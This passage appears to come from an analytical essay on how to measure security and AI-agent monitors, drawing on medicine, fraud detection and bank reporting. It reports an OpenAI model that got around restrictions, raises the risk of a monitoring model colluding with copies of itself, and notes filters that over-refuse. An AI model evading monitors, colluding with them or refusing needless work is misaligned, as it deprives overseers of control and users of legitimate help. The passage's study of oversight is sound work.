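The last column does not depend on how many sessions the monitor read. If *k* serious sessions occurred, the monitor would miss them all with probability (1 − *d*)ᵏ, which falls to 5 per cent when *k* is about 3/*d*. Reading more sessions lowers the upper limit on how common such behaviour is, but does not reduce the number of serious sessions the monitor may have missed.

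OpenAI's comparison with employees' own reports gives some evidence about *d*, the monitor's detection rate. If employees had reported 60 cases and the monitor had also flagged all of them, the rule of three would put its miss rate for that kind of behaviour below about 5 per cent. Its miss rate for scheming could still be far higher. Planting harmless imitation attacks in the monitor's normal work could supply evidence about *d* much faster.

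When OpenAI announced the monitor, one reader objected that it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's latest models. If that model began to scheme, it might not report other copies of itself. The researcher who had announced the work agreed that this was a concern and that OpenAI needed to measure collusion, but still thought it best to rely mainly on the most capable models. The researcher noted that several monitors, including older models, read each session. The main misbehaviour so far had been excessive determination to complete the task.

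This is a reasonable defence of the monitor against the misbehaviour OpenAI has seen. It does not settle the objection, because a colluding monitor would catch less scheming but could still catch overeager agents as before. Older models help only to the extent that they would not collude too. A monitor can also be lenient without scheming. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models often judge a risky action more leniently when it is presented as their own earlier work than when they see it in a fresh context. A separate monitor should avoid most of that bias.

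Such a record can quickly go out of date, as a later update shows. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a new internal model, trained to work alone for long periods, that had got around restrictions in ways its existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows whole sessions. When it replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

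The replay is better evidence than the quiet weeks, because OpenAI knew the replayed tasks had led to misbehaviour. But it covers only the kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI had already found. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, observed that the models mostly seemed to escape in order to report a finished task, and that nobody would hear about escapes for other reasons.

An old record still provides some evidence after a change of model, but perhaps not much. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which driverless cars move to a setting where adverse conditions are less common. Even so, 1,000 scenarios without a failure in the old setting replaced only about 120 in the new one. The ratio depends on the example's assumptions and may not hold for AI monitors.

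### Simulating a longer record

Developers can also generate many trials before releasing a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and had the new model write the next reply. An automated auditor then checked the replies for misbehaviour. They note two remaining problems: simulating enough conversations and having an auditor sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour. These correspond to *n* and *d*.

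For GPT-5.4, the team registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003 per cent or more. The rule of three gives the same upper bound for 100,000 conversations without an incident. Much rarer behaviour could still matter in a product with a billion users.

The simulated trials must also resemble real use. For one known form of cheating, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix.

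*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that this kind of simulation is less precise when events are very rare, and uses a statistical method that works in stages. The method estimates the chance of a mildly bad outcome, then the chance of a worse one given the mild one, and so on, and multiplies the results. Three stages with a 1 per cent chance each would give a probability of one in a million without millions of trials. Tests of the method on 12 language models found cases in which the models consumed excessive computing resources. The method makes sense for behaviour that comes in degrees, but would probably work less well for a model that behaved perfectly until it detected a chance to do serious harm.

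### Holding back pay

If evidence takes years to arrive, an employer can delay some of the pay until it does. *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) derives the best contract for a manager who can reduce the risk of rare, large losses, such as a refinery explosion, when nobody can observe how careful the manager is.

Let λ be the yearly rate of losses if the manager takes care, and λ + Δλ the rate if not. Neglect saves the manager effort worth *B* a year. Let *H* be the amount of expected future pay that the manager forfeits when a loss occurs. Over a short time d*t*, neglect brings a benefit of *B* d*t* but raises the expected penalty by Δλ*H* d*t*. Taking care is worthwhile if

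*H* ≥ *B*/Δλ

The risks in the earlier example were 5 and 10 per cent, so Δλ is 0.05. If a defender gains $10,000 a year from neglect, each breach must cost the defender at least $200,000 to offset that gain.

Few employees could pay such a fine. The manager in the model starts with no money and has limited liability, so the penalty has to come out of future pay. The contract therefore begins with an unpaid probation, during which the value of the promised pay grows as long as no loss occurs. When that value reaches a threshold, the manager starts receiving a steady wage. A loss reduces the value by *H*, stops the wage and returns the manager to probation.

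After repeated losses, the defender may have too little promised pay left to lose. If a breach cuts that pay from $300,000 to $100,000, the next one can cost the defender only $100,000, which is not enough to deter neglect. The contract of Biais and colleagues deals with this by shrinking the job. If the defender protects half as many systems, neglect saves only $5,000 a year, and a $100,000 penalty is enough to deter it.

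This arrangement can give defenders a reason to take care before anyone knows which of them are good, but it does not reveal that any sooner. Even a careful defender will eventually have a breach and lose pay through bad luck.

The necessary penalty becomes unrealistic when losses are very rare. If care reduces the yearly risk from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, the same defender must face a penalty of $10 million. The penalty must also rise if breaches go unnoticed, from $200,000 to $400,000 if only half are discovered. A defender facing such a large penalty has a strong reason to hide a breach.

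Short tenure is another difficulty. The model has no fixed end date and assumes both sides will keep to the contract. An analyst who plans to leave in two years has little to fear from a breach discovered in the fifth, unless the deferred pay remains at risk after the analyst leaves. Deferral is also expensive, because people usually value a distant payment less than an immediate one. An employer would probably have to pay a normal salary and defer only a bonus, which leaves less to forfeit.

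A delayed reward may have no effect on an AI system. A developer may replace a model within months, long before a ten-year record exists, and a reward given after training ends cannot change how that model behaves. The promise of a later reward would influence the model only if it cared about the reward and believed the promise.

It may make more sense to defer payment to the company that supplies the monitor. A customer could hold back part of the fee, or the contract could make the supplier pay for breaches the monitor missed. The supplier has assets and may still exist in ten years, although a large enough breach could cost more than the company is worth.

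An operator can also shrink an AI defender's role after a failure, restricting it to less important systems, and expand the role as its record improves. This limits the damage from the next failure even if the AI has no preference about the size of its role.

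## What can be learned from attacks that were blocked?

Blocking an action removes the best evidence about whether it was harmful. This limits what a log of blocked actions can show, even though the log seems more informative than a quiet record because each entry is something the monitor did. If a monitor stops an AI agent from running a command, nobody finds out whether the command would have wiped a customer database or only cleared some old files. Actions that the monitor allows do have consequences, but staff rarely examine them unless something visibly goes wrong. The monitor's decisions therefore shape the data that its employer later uses to judge it and train its replacement.

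### Selective labels

In machine learning, a label is the right answer for a case, such as "attack" or "harmless". Labels are *selective* when an earlier decision determines which cases get one. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail. The court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. Court records therefore cannot fully test a program that would have released different people, because they don't show whether defendants kept in jail would have returned.

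Lakkaraju and colleagues get round this problem with a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and one judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants while another releases 800 of 1,000. Researchers take the 900 released by the lenient judge and remove the 100 that the program rates as riskiest, as if they had been jailed. If fewer of the remaining 800 failed to return to court than of the 800 released by the strict judge, the program's selection was better. The same comparison could work for security analysts who differ in caution, but it gives no information about actions that even the most lenient analyst would block.

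Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias, which can arise when only selected patients receive the definitive test for a disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work on it by Begg and Greenes from 1983. A similar bias can make a monitor look much better than it is. Suppose analysts investigate all 179 alarms from the invented monitor that catches 80 of 100 attacks, but only a random 5 per cent of the 9,821 actions it did not flag. In that sample they can expect to find one of the 20 missed attacks. They would then know of 81 attacks, 80 of which the monitor caught, and might conclude that it catches 99 per cent.

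Each unflagged action had a one in 20 chance of review, so counting the one miss they found as about 20 brings the estimate back to 80 per cent. This correction works only if every case has some chance of getting a label. De-Arteaga and colleagues, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), point out that this is rarely a reasonable assumption, because some cases always get the same decision. If a monitor blocks every command that touches a password file, reweighting cannot show how many of those commands were harmless.

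### When a good warning looks wrong

In medicine, a warning often leads to treatment that prevents the predicted event. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in 2019 that this success would make prognostic models look less accurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, blood pressure stays up and the warning looks like a false alarm.

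Suppose the model warns about 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop low blood pressure without extra treatment, and the treatment prevents it in 30 of them. Another 20 patients, whom the model did not warn about, also develop it.

| | Without the extra treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among the 100 warned patients | 60 | 30 |
| Cases among other patients | 20 | 20 |
| Precision | 60% | 30% |
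| Detection rate | 75% | 60% |

Both measures have fallen although the model has not changed, and a better treatment would lower them further. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When a model's warnings raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured detection rate differed from the true value by about 40 per cent, and its measured precision by about 65 per cent. A hospital that relied on the measured figures might abandon a model that was saving patients.

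Ansari and colleagues correct the figures by estimating how many events the treatment prevented and adding them back. In the example, a hospital that knew the treatment halves the risk could infer that the 30 recorded cases would have been 60 without it. The correction worked well in their simulations, but it needs a good estimate of the treatment's effect. Such an estimate is harder to get for a monitor that blocks actions outright, because there is no recorded harm to scale up. It would have to come from data collected before the monitor went live, or from actions that someone allowed to proceed.

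Good accuracy figures can also mislead. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that gives certain transplant patients with lung failure a 9 per cent chance of survival. The hospital reserves an artificial-lung machine for patients with at least a 10 per cent chance, so these patients go without it and die. Their deaths seem to confirm the prediction, and the next version of the model puts the chance at zero. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines harmful models whose measured accuracy holds up, and finds that a fall in a model's measured ability to tell high-risk from low-risk patients may indicate a benefit.

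Using one model can also make the data for another less reliable. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation based on 130,000 critical-care admissions, in which using models to predict death or kidney injury could impair the later performance of those models and of others. A company with several monitors could have the same problem, since an attack that one monitor stops is never recorded as a harm in the data for the others.

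### One retraining cycle

Retraining on a misleading score can produce a worse monitor. Suppose a company's AI agents search for login credentials 1,000 times a month, and 300 of those searches would lead to harm if nothing stopped them. Each month the company trains a new monitor on the previous month's records, which count an action as harmful if harm followed. The monitor blocks any type of action whose estimated risk is above 5 per cent.

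| Month | Estimated risk of a credential search | Searches blocked | Harm recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No monitor yet | 0 | 300 |
| 2 | 30% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 0% | 0 | 300 |
| 4 | 30% | 1,000 | 0 |

In month 2 the monitor prevents all 300 harms, but its record shows 1,000 alarms and no harm, so its precision appears to be zero. A successor trained on that record will treat credential searches as safe. Most companies would notice an error this crude, but it is easier to make when the records don't show where someone intervened, as is common in medicine.

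Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed this process mathematically. Let *r* be a model's estimate of the risk for some type of case, and *h*(*r*) the risk that remains once people have acted on that estimate. Retraining on the new outcomes gives

next estimate = *h*(*r*)

A higher estimate prompts more intervention, so *h* falls as *r* rises. Retraining would leave exactly one estimate unchanged. If a small rise in the estimate around that point cuts the remaining risk by at least as much, the estimates swing back and forth between two values, as they do in the table. If people respond less strongly, the estimates can settle.

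A risk score that has stabilised can still lead to the wrong treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a patient whose risk is 50 per cent untreated and 10 per cent treated. The score might stabilise at 30 per cent, because that score prompts mild treatment, which lowers the risk to 30 per cent. The forecast is then accurate, but the patient needed the treatment appropriate to a risk of 50 per cent.

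Leaving blocked cases out of the training data means that a new model learns mostly from the attacks the old one missed. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes this problem at the payments company Stripe, which blocks card payments that its model scores as likely fraud. A year after training the first model, Stripe trained a second with the same method and amount of data, and it did much worse in both validation and live use. Fraudsters had changed their behaviour somewhat, but Manapat did not think that explained so large a drop. The first model had already removed the fraud it could recognise, so little of it was left for the second to learn from. A model trained this way may be good at catching the leftover fraud but poor at catching the ordinary kind, which comes back once the old model is gone. Manapat gave no figures for the decline, so it is hard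 to say how much of it was due to the missing cases.

A model that learns only from cases it accepts can also improve its measured score by choosing which cases to accept. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which the measured error keeps falling until the model reaches the limit of its permitted range. Similarly, an employer who judged monitors only by the harm among the actions they passed would give the best score to one that passed almost nothing.

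### Silent running and random audits

One way to avoid these distortions is to run a model on live cases without letting anyone act on its output. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* calls this a silent trial and notes that the trial's length depends partly on how often the outcome occurs. A company that faces one real attack a month would need 20 months to see 20. During that time the silent monitor prevents nothing. If an older monitor stays on to protect the company, it will block some attacks and hide their outcomes. Analysts can still investigate every case on which the two monitors disagree.

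Experts can also review a random sample of the actions that a live monitor let through. This doesn't weaken security, but it takes a lot of time. If the invented monitor missed 20 attacks among 9,821 unflagged actions, reviewers who read 500 would have about a 35 per cent chance of finding none. They would need to read nearly 1,400 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The method becomes impractical when misses are much rarer. In Axelsson's imaginary office, a monitor that caught 18 of the day's 20 intrusion records would leave two misses among nearly a million other records, and reviewers would need to read almost 300,000 for an even chance of finding at least one.

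Reviewers can find more misses by looking where misses are likely. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content* (2026) presents a test for content filters built from posts on the social network Bluesky. The test includes 1,000 random posts and another 1,000 that Bluesky's moderation service had left unlabelled although they closely resembled posts it had labelled. The look-alikes are a good place to search for missed harm, but the share of harmful posts among them is a poor estimate of the share across the network.

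*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) suggests that insurers choose claims to investigate at random, but give the more suspicious ones a higher chance of selection. An insurer that always investigates the most suspicious claims may never learn the true pattern of fraud, however many claims it investigates. With random selection, an insurer that records each claim's chance of being chosen can weight the results to estimate total fraud. Security teams could choose unflagged actions for review in the same way, though the audit can only find attacks that reviewers can recognise.

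### Letting some blocked cases through

Audits of unflagged cases do not show whether the blocked ones were really dangerous. Stripe's solution was to let a random 5 per cent of the payments it would have blocked go through, and wait to see whether the cardholders disputed them. Each of these payments then stands for 20. Manapat illustrated the calculation with a million made-up payments, where a score above 50 normally leads to a block:

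| Score | Payments | Allowed through | Fraud among those allowed | Estimated fraud in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

The model's estimated precision is 80 per cent, and its detection rate is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89 per cent. The same weights also let Stripe use the payments to train the next model. To learn this, Stripe allowed 4,000 frauds that it could have stopped.

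Manapat recommended using that budget where the model's predictions are least certain, by releasing many payments that score just above 50 and very few that score near 100. This makes the estimates less stable. If Stripe released one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each would count as 10,000 payments, and a single one could make the monthly figures jump. Repeated attempts by the same fraudster are also not independent, so Manapat's solution was to allow or block a whole checkout session at once.

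Hospitals can do something similar with a hold-out set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a risk score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues discuss a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which helps doctors decide who should take aspirin. Patients in the hold-out set receive the usual care, and their outcomes supply clean data for the next version of the score. They also bear a higher risk, so the set should be as small as possible. Suppose *n* of *N* patients are in it. The harm to them is proportional to *n*, while the harm to the rest from an inaccurate score is roughly proportional to *N*/√*n*, because estimation errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. For constants *a* and *b*,

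total harm ≈ *an* + *bN*/√*n*

This is smallest when *n* = (*bN*/2*a*)^(2/3). A population 1,000 times larger needs a hold-out set only 100 times larger, so the share of people who go without the score falls tenfold. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that omitting the hold-out set is often unethical, because everyone then gets a biased score. Ansari and colleagues are more worried about the patients in the hold-out set, especially once doctors have come to rely on the score.

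When a monitor blocks an AI agent's actions, letting some of them proceed to see what happens makes sense only if the employer can tolerate the damage. A company might let an agent delete a temporary file it can restore, but no sensible company would let a suspected theft of customer data continue. The evidence will therefore come from minor cases, and the monitor may be either more accurate or less accurate on serious ones.

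For serious cases, a company can at least keep a log of near misses, meaning attacks that got past some safeguards before another stopped them. If a monitor stops an agent's search for credentials, the company can record which credentials were within reach, which systems they would have opened and which safeguard stopped the search. This takes skilled staff time, and someone still has to judge what would have happened otherwise, often a person who benefits if their catches sound important. Like Gibbons's count of alarms, the log omits deterred and undetected attacks.

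### Counting what two monitors missed

Two monitors working side by side can provide an estimate of how many attacks both missed. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, researchers catch some, mark them and put them back. The share of marked fish in a second catch indicates what share of all the fish they marked.

Suppose monitor A catches 40 real attacks and monitor B catches 30, with 24 in common. B caught 24 of A's 40, or 60 per cent. If B is equally good at catching the attacks that A missed, its 30 catches are 60 per cent of the total, so there were 50 attacks:

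*N* = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

Together the monitors caught 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 attacks (subtracting the 24 that both caught), which leaves about four that both missed. Chance alone could easily make the true number anywhere from zero to about nine. The calculation also requires that analysts remove false alarms first and that both monitors check every attack, so neither can block one before the other has checked it.

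The greater difficulty is the assumption that the monitors fail independently. An attack that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. Let *θ* be the odds that B catches an attack that A caught, divided by the odds that B catches one that A missed. Sixteen attacks were caught only by A and six only by B, so the number missed by both is

*θ* × (16 × 6) / 24 = 4*θ*

| *θ* | Attacks missed by both | Total attacks | A's true detection rate |
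|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 4 | 50 | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 54 | 74% |
| 5 | 20 | 66 | 61% |
| 10 | 40 | 86 | 47% |

All four rows fit the same counts of 40, 30 and 24, so we can't tell from the counts which row is correct. If *θ* is above 1, as it will be when the monitors share blind spots, the standard estimate is too low.

Some evidence suggests that language models share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different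 companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Buying monitors from two suppliers may therefore add less protection than it seems to.

These figures measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, but *θ* depends on how often both are wrong about the same case, so the figures don't give a value for *θ*. A monitor that only flags or passes actions can miss an attack in only one way, so two monitors that miss the same attack always make the same mistake. Still, it would be unwise to assume that *θ* is 1 for two language models. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct.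 An AI reviewer that audits unflagged actions could overrate a monitor for the same reason.

Monitors are more likely to fail independently if they use different evidence, such as an agent's commands for one and network traffic for the other. Reports from people can also serve as a second source, but people miss certain kinds of incidents too. OpenAI's internal monitor had flagged everything that employees reported, so capture-recapture would estimate that no incidents were missed by both, whatever the true number.

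## What makes monitors flag too much?

When attacks are rare and misses do serious harm, even the best threshold can produce mostly false alarms. A monitor flags too much only when some of its alarms do more harm than they can be expected to prevent. This often happens because whoever sets the threshold is blamed for misses, while someone else has to deal with the false alarms.

### The best threshold

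Let *q* be the probability that a particular case is an attack, given everything the monitor knows about it. Let *C* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If the monitor flags the case, the expected cost is (1 − *q*)*C*, because the alarm is wasted if the case is harmless. If the monitor lets it pass, the expected cost is *qM*. Flagging is cheaper when *qM* > (1 − *q*)*C*, which rearranges to

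*q* > *C*/(*C* + *M*)

For example, a false alarm might waste $10 of an analyst's time and a miss might cost $10,000. The threshold for flagging a case is then 10/10,010, or about 0.1 per cent. A case with a 0.2 per cent chance of being an attack is almost certainly harmless, but letting it pass has an expected cost of $20, while flagging it costs about $10.

The base rate affects *q*. If one case in 10,000 is an attack, a case reaches the threshold when its features are about ten times as common among attacks as among harmless cases.

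The formula assumes that an alarm always prevents the harm. If people act on only half the alarms, each alarm prevents half as much harm on average, and the threshold should rise to about 0.2 per cent.

### When others pay for the false alarms

Suppose the monitor is a contractor who loses $10,000 for every miss but bears only 10 cents of the cost of each false alarm, because the client's staff do the checking. The contractor's own best threshold for flagging is then a probability of 0.10/10,000.10, or about one in 100,000.

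| Chance that the case is an attack | Expected loss if it passes | Expected cost of flagging, to everyone | Expected cost of flagging, to the contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 | $9.90 | $0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 | $10 | $0.10 |
| 1 in 50,000 | $0.20 | $10 | $0.10 |

The contractor will flag all three cases, although only the first alarm is worth its cost. A contractor who paid nothing for false alarms would do best to flag everything.

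Only the ratio of the two penalties affects the threshold, so doubling both would not change the contractor's behaviour, while doubling only the penalty for misses would increase over-flagging. An AI filter whose training penalises harmful answers much more than needless refusals can become over-cautious in the same way.

### When reviewers run out of time

The formula also assumes that analysts can review every case above the threshold. Suppose 1,000 cases a day have at least a 0.1 per cent chance of being an attack, but the analysts can check only 100. If the monitor ranks the cases, the analysts should check the 100 most suspicious. The effective threshold is then the hundredth case's chance of being an attack, say 2 per cent.

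Checking a less suspicious case now means not checking a more suspicious one. At the margin, that gives up a 2 per cent chance of preventing a $10,000 loss, so the real cost of an alarm is about $200 instead of $10. The employer should also hire more analysts, since another $10 of their time would prevent about $200 of harm.

The ranking of alarms greatly affects how many attacks analysts reach. If six of the 1,000 flagged cases are attacks and four of those are in the top 100, analysts who check the top 100 will reach four attacks, compared with an average of 0.6 if they check 100 at random.

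### Fines and bank reports

Money laundering means moving the proceeds of crime so that they look legitimate. To catch it, many countries require banks to act as monitors and report transfers they find suspicious. In the United States, banks send these reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which passes them to investigators. A bank can face a large fine for failing to report laundering, but none for reporting an innocent customer. Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, was one of the innocent customers reported.

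*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models what happens when these fines become too high. A transfer is laundering with probability *α*. The bank can pay *m* to examine it and receive a signal that suspicion is high or low, which is correct with probability *δ*. The bank can then pay *c* to file a report. The government sees whether the bank filed a report, but not which signal the bank received. It decides how thoroughly to investigate, and if it finds laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank *F*.

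In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 transfers are money laundering, and the bank's signal is correct 90 per cent of the time.

| | High signal | Low signal |
|---|---|---|
| Laundering | 90 | 10 |
| Legal | 90 | 810 |

If the bank reports only the high signals, half of its 180 reports concern laundering. Of the 820 transfers it does not report, 10 (1.2 per cent) involve laundering.

The government chooses *I*, the probability that its investigation uncovers the truth. In the model, thoroughness is increasingly expensive, with a cost of *kI*². Prosecuting a launderer prevents a share *ρ* of the harm *h*. For a transfer with probability *q* of being laundering, the government therefore maximises *qρhI* − *kI*², which gives

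*I* = *qρh*/2*k*

To keep the numbers simple, let *ρh*/2*k* equal 1, so that *I* equals *q*. The government then uncovers half of the laundering in the reported transfers, or 45 cases, and almost none of the rest. If the bank reports all 1,000 transfers, the government cannot tell the suspicious ones from the others. It investigates each with a 10 per cent chance of success and uncovers ten cases, the same number as if it had received no reports.

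A high enough fine makes the bank do this. A transfer with a low signal has a 1.2 per cent chance of being laundering, and the government has a 1.2 per cent chance of finding out. The chance of a fine is the product of these, about one in 6,700. If a report costs the bank $50, filing one becomes the cheaper choice when

*F* > *c*/(*qI*) ≈ $336,000

The fine must also be high enough for the bank to examine transfers at all. If examining one costs $1, examining every transfer and reporting those with high signals costs an average of $10 per transfer, including the reports. This protects the bank in the 9 per cent of cases where it catches laundering, of which the government would otherwise have found 1.2 per cent. It is worthwhile if the fine is at least about $9,100. If the fine is between $9,100 and $336,000, the bank examines transfers and reports only the suspicious ones. Takáts calls this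 pattern an "Information Laffer curve", because prosecutions first rise with the fine and later fall back to where they started.

Less obviously, fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. If the harm grew by 50%, the government would investigate unreported transfers 50% more. The bank would then be more likely to be caught, so it would start reporting everything once the fine reached about $224,000. A $300,000 fine that had worked well before would now produce useless reports.

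### Lower fines or a fee for each report

The simplest remedy Takáts proposes is to reduce the fines. Another is a safe harbour, in which the regulator guarantees a bank with good reporting that it will face no fines for some period. This would relieve the pressure to report everything, though the bank might become careless.

Takáts also suggests charging banks a fee for each report. Each extra report makes all the others less informative, and without a fee, the bank that files it has no reason to take that into account. The government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to change which transfers banks report, not to raise revenue.

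A fee becomes necessary if reports are very cheap compared with the work of examining transfers. Suppose software cuts the cost of a report in the example from $50 to 10 cents, while examining a transfer still costs $1. The bank will examine transfers and report selectively only if the fine is at least about $930, but once the fine passes about $670 it would rather report everything, so no fine alone will make it report selectively. Adding a $10 fee would restore a range of fines that work. The same problem could easily arise with automated monitors, because each extra alarm costs almost nothing.

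Some field evidence suggests that people become more selective when raising an alarm inconveniences them. *Professional Motivations in the Public Sector* (Chalfin and Goncalves, 2022) studied police officers near the end of their shifts, when an arrest is more likely to keep them at work late. The officers made fewer arrests then, but the arrests were of higher quality. An arrest is a much more serious step than a bank report, so the effect on bank reports may differ in size.

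### Do banks really cry wolf?

The American figures up to 2004 fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and broader measures of fines had been rising since the 1990s. Reports by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But prosecutions for money laundering fell after peaking in 1999, while estimates of the amount laundered were roughly stable. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks seemed to be filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

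This is suggestive, but Takáts had only a few years of national totals and no comparison group. Prosecutions can fall for other reasons, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities after the September 2001 attacks. FinCEN's complaint is more direct evidence of defensive reporting, although it doesn't show that fewer launderers went to prison as a result.

*Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) describes how the United States and the Netherlands both moved from fixed rules, such as reporting all cash transactions above a certain sum, towards letting banks judge what was suspicious. In the United States, reports by banks and similar institutions rose from 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007, while in the Netherlands, reports other than those from money-transfer businesses fell from about 50,600 in 2005 to 25,100 in 2007. Dutch convictions for money laundering rose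 from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007, and the Dutch authorities judged 48 per cent of the banks' reports in 2007 to be truly suspicious.

Dutch businesses risked little by not reporting. The maximum fine was €150,000, and Unger and van Waarden put the chance of being fined at almost nil, whereas American banks had paid fines of $24 million to $80 million. This comparison supports Takáts, but the two countries differed in other ways. In 2005 the Dutch raised one of the banks' fixed reporting thresholds from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have reduced reports regardless of the fines. Money laundering had been a separate crime in the Netherlands only since 2001, so convictions might have risen anyway. The Dutch authorities could also check reports against police and tax records, which made it easier to pick out the useful ones.

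Unger and van Waarden doubt that the United States could copy the low fines, because harsh penalties and frequent lawsuits are common throughout its legal system. Dutch banks' restraint in reporting also did not last. The Dutch central bank, DNB, later said that the number of unusual transactions reported by banks had "risen sharply". Banks were tightening their controls and updating neglected customer files at the time, so some of the increase may have been reports they should have made earlier.

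The best evidence against a general crying-wolf effect comes from Italy. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used confidential data on 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, 325 of which the authorities inspected. They compared the change in reporting at each inspected bank with the change at similar uninspected banks, and found that inspections led to about 18 per cent more reports.

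Italy's financial intelligence unit, which rates the risk of each report, received about 1.7 more high-rated and 1.6 more low-rated reports per bank each quarter, and the share of high-rated reports did not change significantly. If the banks had merely been protecting themselves, most of the extra reports should have been low-rated. A later version of the study, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks’ reporting of suspicious transactions* (2024), also looked at whether investigators followed up the reports, and again found that the increase was not concentrated among the weak ones.

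Inspectors do not choose banks at random, so some difference between the two groups could explain part of the result. If the result holds, it is compatible with Takáts's model, in which stronger incentives improve reporting up to a point and then make it worse. Almost all of the Italian effect came from inspections that led to disciplinary action, which ranged from letters of reprimand to requests for fines. These banks had probably been reporting too little. A regulator therefore needs to know whether a bank reports too little or too much before deciding whether to strengthen or weaken its incentives.

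Asking banks to attach a risk score to each report may not solve the problem, because a bank afraid of punishment might inflate its scores just as it inflates its number of reports. Much of the trouble in the model arises because a report is all or nothing. Honest scores would let investigators start with the most suspicious reports, so the weak ones would do less damage. Italian banks do attach scores, and after an inspection they sent 17 per cent more reports that they rated high-risk but only 7 per cent more that they rated low-risk. The intelligence unit's own ratings showed no such shift. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have become sincerely more concerned, or may have wanted to look more diligent.

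According to Berghella (2026), in *Anti-money laundering*, new Italian instructions aim for better, more complete reports and discourage automatic reporting.

### What happens to the people who get the alarms

People who receive alarms have their own thresholds for checking them. If an analyst spends $50 checking each alarm and a missed attack costs the company $10,000, then by the formula above, checking is worthwhile only if at least 0.5 per cent of alarms are real. A monitor that raises ten true alarms and 990 false ones has a precision of 1 per cent, so the analyst checks them all. If lowering the monitor's threshold catches one more attack but adds 3,000 false alarms, precision falls below 0.3 per cent. An analyst who cannot tell the alarms apart would now do better to ignore them all, and the company would then miss every attack, including the ten it caught before.

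Real people rarely calculate like this, but they may learn from experience that alarms are usually false, which is known as warning fatigue or the cry-wolf effect. Hiring more people can fix a shortage of time, but it does not help if they don't believe the alarms. Takáts gives the example of customers who accept a product's terms of service without reading them. Companies add warnings because they fear being sued for leaving one out, and customers stop paying attention to any of them.

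Company accounts may have the same problem, since auditors who fear penalties for omissions may disclose so much that investors cannot pick out what matters. Takáts notes that the annual reports Fortune 500 companies file with regulators grew from an average of 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000. Companies have also become larger and more complicated, so the page counts are only weak evidence of excessive disclosure.

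### Paying for each catch

An employer who worries about idle monitors might pay them for each attack they catch. This rewards the visible part of the job, but it can also encourage monitors to count harmless cases as catches or to help create attacks.

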